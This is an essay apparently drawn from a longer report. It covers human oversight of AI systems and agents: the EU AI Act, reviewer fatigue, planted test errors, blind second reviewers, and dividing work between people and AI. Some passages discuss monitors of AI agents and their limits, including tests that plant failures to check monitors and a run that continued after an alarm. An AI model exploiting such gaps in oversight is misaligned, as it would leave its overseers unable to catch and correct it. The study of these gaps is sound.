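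Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, though the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

At that rate, 100 matches would include 96 wrong and four right. An officer who rejected 80% of the wrong matches and none of the right ones would still pass on 19 wrong matches and four right ones. If a second, equally accurate officer checked those separately, about four of each would remain, so about half of the people identified would be wrong matches. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but the leaders who chose the system had far more influence over how many innocent people came under suspicion.

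In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator, not Uber. She had been watching television, so some of the blame was fair, but she didn't decide to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking or to work without a colleague in the car. The AI Act should help a little because it puts legal duties on providers and deployers, not on the employee overseeing the system. It doesn't stop an employer from disciplining that employee.

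### The case for the duty

A duty of oversight can be worth having even if the overseer misses many errors. Under Article 26 the overseer must have authority, and under Article 14 they must be able to disregard the system in any particular situation. An employee whose manager wants faster approvals can then cite the law to resist that pressure. This matters most where the organisation rewards approval, since a reviewer who refuses without legal backing may just be seen as difficult. The duties haven't taken effect yet, so nobody has been able to test whether employees will rely on them.

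The people affected also gain someone to appeal to. *Better together*, a 2025 article on the AI Act, treats accountability as a separate reason for oversight, alongside the hope that people will correct errors and bias. If someone is refused a loan because the agency confused them with a namesake, they can explain this to a person, who can look at evidence the algorithm never had.

Appeals also make reviewers' job easier. Suppose an algorithm refuses 1,000 applications and 20 of the refusals are wrong. If half of the wrongly refused people appeal, and 5% of the others do, the reviewer gets 59 cases, including 10 wrong refusals. About one in six of these cases contains an error, compared with one in 50 of all refusals, and each appeal gives the reviewer a reason to check something specific. The research on rare targets suggests that people would catch far more errors this way.

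Green answers that appealing puts the work on people already harmed, many of whom lack the time or knowledge to do it. In this example, ten wrongly refused applicants never appeal. A right to appeal is therefore a poor substitute for an accurate system, but that is hardly a reason to take the right away. Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions, but does want governments to stop treating their presence as proof of safety.

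### One decision or fifty steps?

These rules are easiest to apply when a machine produces one result and a person decides what to do with it. Suppose instead that a manager asks an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent collects 200 applications, drops everyone without a degree, ranks the rest and proposes five people to interview. The manager approves the five. Formally, this approval is the decision, but most of the applicants had already lost their chance when the agent chose to filter by degree.

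Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the filtering could itself be an automated decision, because the manager draws strongly on its results. A court would have to extend the judgment to reach that conclusion, since SCHUFA concerned a single score that one company supplied to another. The employer might then have to explain to rejected applicants a filter that nobody asked for and that the agent might not use next time.

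Someone also has to notice that the AI Act applies. Its duties depend largely on what a system is for, and an agent sold for general office work may start screening job applicants, a high-risk use, after one instruction from a manager. A company that puts a general system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, and the manager is unlikely to know this.

A stop button is harder to design for an agent too. If the clerk stopped the invoice agent after its seventh payment, eight suppliers would be unpaid and a false account number might still be in the file for next month. To halt "in a safe state", the agent would have to undo or at least list its unfinished changes. The clerk also couldn't "reverse the output" once the money had gone. Article 14 says oversight must suit a system's level of autonomy, so regulators have grounds to demand more for agents,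 but it doesn't say whether a person should check the plan, each action or the result. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, which affects who may assess an agent but not how people must oversee it.

The two-person rule would adapt better, because it applies to any action based on a match. However many steps an agent took to find a face, the deployer would still need two people to confirm the match before anyone acted on it.

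The Pentagon's directive has the opposite difficulty. One program might detect vehicles, another classify them as hostile, and a third rank them and propose a weapon for each, with an operator approving the final list. Because the operator selects the targets, the directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous and doesn't require the senior review that an autonomous weapon would need. This holds even if the operator approves every target without seeing how the programs chose them.

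## Which arrangements make human decisions count?

A law can require a person's approval, but whoever sets up the review decides what that person sees, how long they have and what happens when they object. Researchers have tested many review designs, usually one at a time and on single decisions, so the case for using them to oversee agents often rests on evidence from other kinds of tasks.

### Fewer prompts and more time

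One remedy is to have reviewers focus on a few actions instead of many. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products do this. Some let users approve a plan once instead of every step. "Always allow" rules reduce the number of prompts by letting the agent do more without review. Running the agent in isolation is safe only if the isolation is set up correctly. Screening actions by risk could combine few prompts with strong protection. According to the paper, no known product did this, though Anthropic's automated check comes close.

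Fewer prompts could help because the reviewer would tire less and bad actions would make up a larger share of the prompts. People are better at finding things that turn up more often. If 50 prompts include one bad action and the software drops 40 harmless ones, the bad action is one in ten instead of one in 50.

The evidence that people decide better when they see fewer prompts is weaker than the argument for it. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so preventing fatigue would not have been enough. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts did no better than people who saw 18.

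Someone also has to choose which prompts to keep. A rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions would miss the edit to the supplier's file, because the clerk can reverse it, even though that edit redirects the money to a thief. Salerno and colleagues suggest that each prompt show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help with a deleted folder but not with the supplier's file.

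Staging gives the reviewer time, because the agent works on a copy and nothing outside it changes until a person releases the work. The software maintainer who refused an agent's harmful change had this advantage. Staging also lets a person see related changes together. It delays those changes, but the delay often costs little. For example, at 5% annual interest, holding $60,000 of payments overnight costs about $8.

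Undo is weaker than staging because it starts after the action. Wang and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of failure when outside effects remain after a system returns to an earlier state. For example, restoring the supplier's file does not recall a payment or an email. Neither staging nor undo makes anyone check the agent's actions, as the accounts of Lavender suggest.

### Evidence that the agent did not supply

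A reviewer who sees only the agent's account can check whether it is consistent but not whether it is true. To check whether it is true, the reviewer needs to compare it with another source, such as the user's original instruction, the warehouse's records or a phone call with the supplier.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment is the best test of this with agents. People caught far more bad requests when they saw their own rule and the steps behind the request, but they also took longer and raised more false alarms. In the chest X-ray experiment, too, the patient's history helped radiologists more than the AI's estimates did.

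This remedy fails when the evidence only looks independent. A clerk who checks a payment against the supplier's file learns nothing if the agent has already edited the file. If a thief sends a letter with new account details, a clerk who calls the number on the letter will reach the thief, who will confirm the new account. The clerk needs a copy of the file from before the agent started, and the supplier's phone number from before the letter arrived.

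### Deciding before seeing the answer

People who see an AI's answer first tend to reason from it, so several researchers have asked them to decide before seeing it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than designs that showed the suggestion with an explanation. People least liked the designs that best kept them from accepting wrong suggestions. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from these designs.

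Renée Richardson Gosline's group asked people to state their own reasons before acting. According to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 IDE Annual Conference* (2026), this changed their behaviour without meaningfully slowing them down. It may not have made them more accurate, because a first opinion can be hard to give up.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets covering more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they rejected 80% of its wrong advice but accepted only 34% of its correct advice. In the farming trial, by contrast, participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against them. People may be more likely to keep their first opinion when an AI only gives an answer than when it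 argues fluently for an hour.

To record a full judgment before seeing an agent's proposal, a person would have to do the task themselves. But a clerk can still write down beforehand the decisions that call for judgment, such as whom to pay first if cash runs short.

### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first answer

Berger and colleagues mainly wanted to test an alternative to AI advice in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, who also sees no AI advice, breaks the tie.

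The two people can overrule the AI only when both disagree with it. Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent. Both people are right and the AI is wrong with probability h²(1 − a). Both are wrong and the AI is right with probability (1 − h)²a. The arrangement therefore beats the AI alone when

a < h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

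Two people who are each right 80% of the time would improve on any AI that is right less than about 94% of the time, even if the AI is more accurate than either of them.

Berger and colleagues calculated how this would have worked in their data by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI. In all ten datasets, the arrangement was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, which people working alone could barely tell from real ones.

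However, people often got the same cases wrong as the AI, and tiebreakers rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time. Out of 100 cases, the person and the AI disagreed on about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those. By the published averages, tiebreakers also settled about 21 of the 34 correctly, compared with 17 or 18 for people with advice. On average, then, using people as tiebreakers worked better than asking them to weigh advice, but not clearly better than always accepting the AI's answer.

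It also did about 12 points worse than advice on the cases the AI got wrong. If mistakes in those cases do serious harm, the action should wait when there is a disagreement until someone finds more evidence, instead of being put to a vote.

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one missed, but not errors that neither can see in the material they are given. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and all of them together found 93, so different reviewers catch different errors. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, made by deleting information from the paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up when reviewers pool their findings. For the clerk, a missing invoice is an omission, and a colleague who reads the same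 list of fifteen payments won't notice it, though a statement from the supplier might show it.

### Errors planted on purpose

Measuring a catch rate requires known errors, which airports create through threat image projection. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this, and that airports use it both to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much. It also makes targets less rare. This matters because, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains, people look at fewer objects in each image when targets seldom appear.

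Clinical laboratories in the United States face a similar test, in which they must process samples alongside those of real patients without being told the results regulators already know. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends that the companies building the most advanced AI test their own staff this way. Apollo has planted failures in agents' records to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

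The result depends on which errors the tester plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had altered. The experts caught 44% of the altered ratings and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound ones. They caught 29% of the errors that moved a rating by two points and 55% of those that moved it by four. A company that plants only blatant errors will therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some images inserted to test airport screeners look artificial, so screeners can learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. People may also try harder when they suspect a test.

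Small organisations also run too few tests to measure precisely how many errors a clerk catches. If a clerk catches 80% of errors and is tested with one planted error a month, a year of tests estimates that rate with a margin of about 23 percentage points either way. With 50 planted errors, the margin is still 11 points.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest using a missed test to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, as well as to lower the person's score. They also warn that records of test results are a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could use for other purposes, and that any measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it.

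### Making vigilance pay

As the earlier arithmetic showed, a clerk can have good personal reasons to approve everything unread, even when the company loses heavily. Armstrong and Shah (2026) call this a moral hazard in *Humans in the Loop*, which draws on three years of interviews and workshops with more than 50 companies. They propose that employers introduce random errors to audit performance and reward workers for vigilance. MIT's full report compares this to random extra screening at airports. Armstrong and Shah did not run a trial of such rewards.

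The arithmetic is promising, though. Let s be the share of prompts that contain a planted error, d the clerk's catch rate when reading, R the reward for each planted error caught and c the cost of reading a prompt. Reading pays for the clerk when

s × d × R > c

If one prompt in 50 is a test, reading a prompt costs 50 cents of the clerk's time, and a clerk who reads catches 90% of errors, the reward for catching a test error has to exceed about $28 to make reading worthwhile for the clerk. At $30, the company would pay about 54 cents per prompt in rewards, compared with the $45 per prompt that careful reading saved it in the earlier example. The required reward doesn't depend on the agent's error rate, so the clerk still has a reason to read as the agent improves.

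A clerk could collect every reward by stopping everything, so the employer would have to penalise needless stops too. The employer must also stop rewarding clerks for letting outputs through. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing volume targets and making sure that reviewers don't benefit when an output passes.

The case for punishment alone is weaker. Holding pilots accountable had little effect in the simulator, and Passi and Singh warn that users without the authority or resources to supervise an agent become "liability sponges", similar to Elish's "moral crumple zones".

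### Rotation and practice without AI

Rotation moves people between reviewing and other work, or between doing a task with AI and without it. It aims to relieve boredom and maintain the skill needed to judge the work. Mackworth's finding that breaks restore attention supports the first aim. Support for the second comes mainly from Bainbridge's argument and mixed evidence from colonoscopy, and no trial has shown how much unaided practice an agent's overseer needs.

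A clerk who pays the invoices by hand one month in twelve gives up about a twelfth of the time the agent saves. An ordinary month contains ordinary invoices, so it gives the clerk little practice at recognising a thief's letter. A rehearsal with a forged letter would teach more, as Bainbridge suggested with simulators. Rotation can also put a newcomer in charge who doesn't know which supplier's goods usually arrive damaged.

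### Letting the AI decide some cases and people the rest

Every remedy so far tries to improve a person's check on the AI. An organisation could instead let the AI decide some cases alone and have people decide the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) works out how to divide the cases and tests the method on fact-checking.

GPT-4o estimated the probability x that a statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates against known answers, so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above one half and "false" otherwise, so its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. Let V(x) be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see x. The AI should decide wherever its accuracy exceeds V(x), and people should decide the rest. We can apply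 this rule without knowing why people err, because V(x) already includes the effects of their effort and biases.

To measure V(x), the researchers had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements. When the AI was at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, well above a coin toss. When it was confident, they would have done better to copy it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true than on those where it was undecided. The best policy gave people only the statements that the AI rated between 33% and 69%. A second experiment then compared five arrangements:

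| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide all, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide all, seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide all, seeing one of three levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

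The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. People improved on that, but only in cases where the AI was unsure, and seeing its estimate in those cases made almost no difference. Dividing the cases between people and the AI, without sharing the AI's advice, was nearly as accurate as the best arrangement and took about a third of the time. It also leaves people to do some of the work unaided.

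Agarwal and colleagues traced people's mistakes mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true. By contrast, two of the same economists had earlier found that radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but discounted the AI. The best way to divide decisions between people and AI may therefore differ for amateurs and professionals.

The method has a serious weakness for high-stakes work, because no person sees the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong. If it makes 1,000 payments alone and is right 95% of the time, 50 wrong payments go out. The experiment also counted every mistake equally. An agent that has accepted a false premise will be confident about everything that follows from it. A finance department also has no store of labelled cases to calibrate its agent with. An AI with more reliable confidence estimates needs less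 human review. Wang and colleagues cite a test of two systems with almost the same accuracy, where people had to review 39% of cases for one and 30% for the other to reach the same reliability.

Including people also helps less as AI improves. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy still sent some statements to people, but its gain over leaving everything to the AI was negligible.

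### A plan for fifteen invoices

For the invoice task, the better-supported remedies combine into a procedure like this:

| Stage | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Clerk | Lists disputed bills and decides whom to pay first if cash runs short |
| During the run | Agent | Prepares payments on a copy of the supplier file and lists its assumptions, with no power to send money |
| Screening | Fixed rules | Hold new bank accounts, repeated invoice numbers and more than $10,000 a day to one supplier |
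| Review | Clerk | Reads all fifteen payments together, phones suppliers about new accounts and checks two other payments at random |
| Second check | Colleague | Judges new accounts and large payments from the original documents, without seeing the clerk's answer |
| Next morning | Clerk | Releases the payments on which both agree |

Suppose the preparation takes 5 minutes, the list 15, two phone calls 20, the random checks 10 and the colleague's work 10. The total is an hour, compared with 50 minutes to answer 50 prompts at a minute each. The extra steps provide evidence from outside the agent, and the clerk sets priorities before the agent can frame that decision.

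The random checks are there because flagging misses some errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food-assistance payments in which AI flagged suspicious cases. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised that to 25. If one of the roughly thirteen unflagged payments in a month were wrong, two random checks would have only about a 15% chance of catching it. But over a year, if 5% of unflagged payments were wrong, 24 checks would have a 71% chance of finding at least one.

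The company would also plant an occasional error, which the software removes before release, and have the clerk do one month's work by hand each year. A supplier's statement every quarter would help expose invoices the agent overlooked. Nobody has tested this combination, so an organisation that adopted it would need the planted errors to find out whether it works.

### Three views of where the person belongs

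Mitchell and colleagues think that developers have built agents around the agent's needs and should rebuild them around the overseer's. They argue that supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They add that training on approval can create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries and simplified plans, which make the next review harder. Their remedies include many of those above, as well as asking overseers questions at important moments, such as what assumption an approval rests on.

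The best argument against putting so many resources into human reviewers is that machines may be better at catching problems. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its testers did, and people missed about a quarter of the bad requests even with Hossain and colleagues' fullest prompt. Mitchell and colleagues can answer that they want automated checks too, and that breaks, planted errors and separate roles keep working when a reviewer's judgment slips. Somebody also has to judge what an automated check cannot, such as whether the goods arrived damaged. That answer justifies keeping people for some decisions, but nobody has tested how much Mitchell and colleagues' whole programme would improve those decisions.

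On a rival view, people would set goals and limits and handle exceptions, while machines would screen routine actions. Brandwine's case for accountability without step-by-step approval gives this view some support, as does the fact-checking result, in which people helped only on the uncertain cases.

This can hide the problem instead of solving it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that if a person is accountable for the work, somebody must also verify the machine that verifies it, and the chain ends with a human reviewer who has limited time. Harmful approvals can also increase even as screening improves. If an agency receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Pistillo and colleagues report that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week and people read about 50. At that pace, reviewing an incident that produced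 5,000 flags would take almost two years. Human responses can also be too slow. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. People also don't reliably set good limits, as Yan's participants showed when they wrote their own rules.

Supporters can reply that rules improve with use, because correcting a bad limit once fixes it for every later run, whereas people learn nothing from approving the hundredth prompt. Pistillo and colleagues, who are wary of this shift, propose safeguards. Companies would plant flaws and measure how many get past both the monitors and the people. They would also publish a list of decisions reserved for humans, such as starting a large training run, and plant flawed proposals among those decisions to see whether the people in charge overrule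 them. The case for the second view depends on how good these tests are.

The third view is that an organisation should not use an agent where no person can oversee it. Green comes close to this view in demanding that agencies produce evidence of workable oversight before they adopt an algorithm. If a company cannot say who would notice a serious error in time to act, and how, then on this view a human signature makes things worse, because it lets the company use the system without first showing that it works.

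The difficulty with this rule is that people make mistakes too. If staff get 3% of some type of decision wrong and an agent that nobody can check gets 1% wrong, refusing to use the agent results in three times as many errors as using it. A strict version of the rule would also forbid the ship's automatic gun.

But someone must first measure that 1%, and measuring it is a form of oversight. The AI that screens for diabetic eye disease works without a specialist because a trial tested it against targets set in advance, and the captain can judge beforehand when the gun is safe to switch on. When an agent writes a five-year strategy or a long-term treatment plan, there may be no way to test it in advance or judge the result clearly afterwards. The 1% would then be a guess, and nobody would have shown that an organisation loses any benefit by refusing to rely on it.
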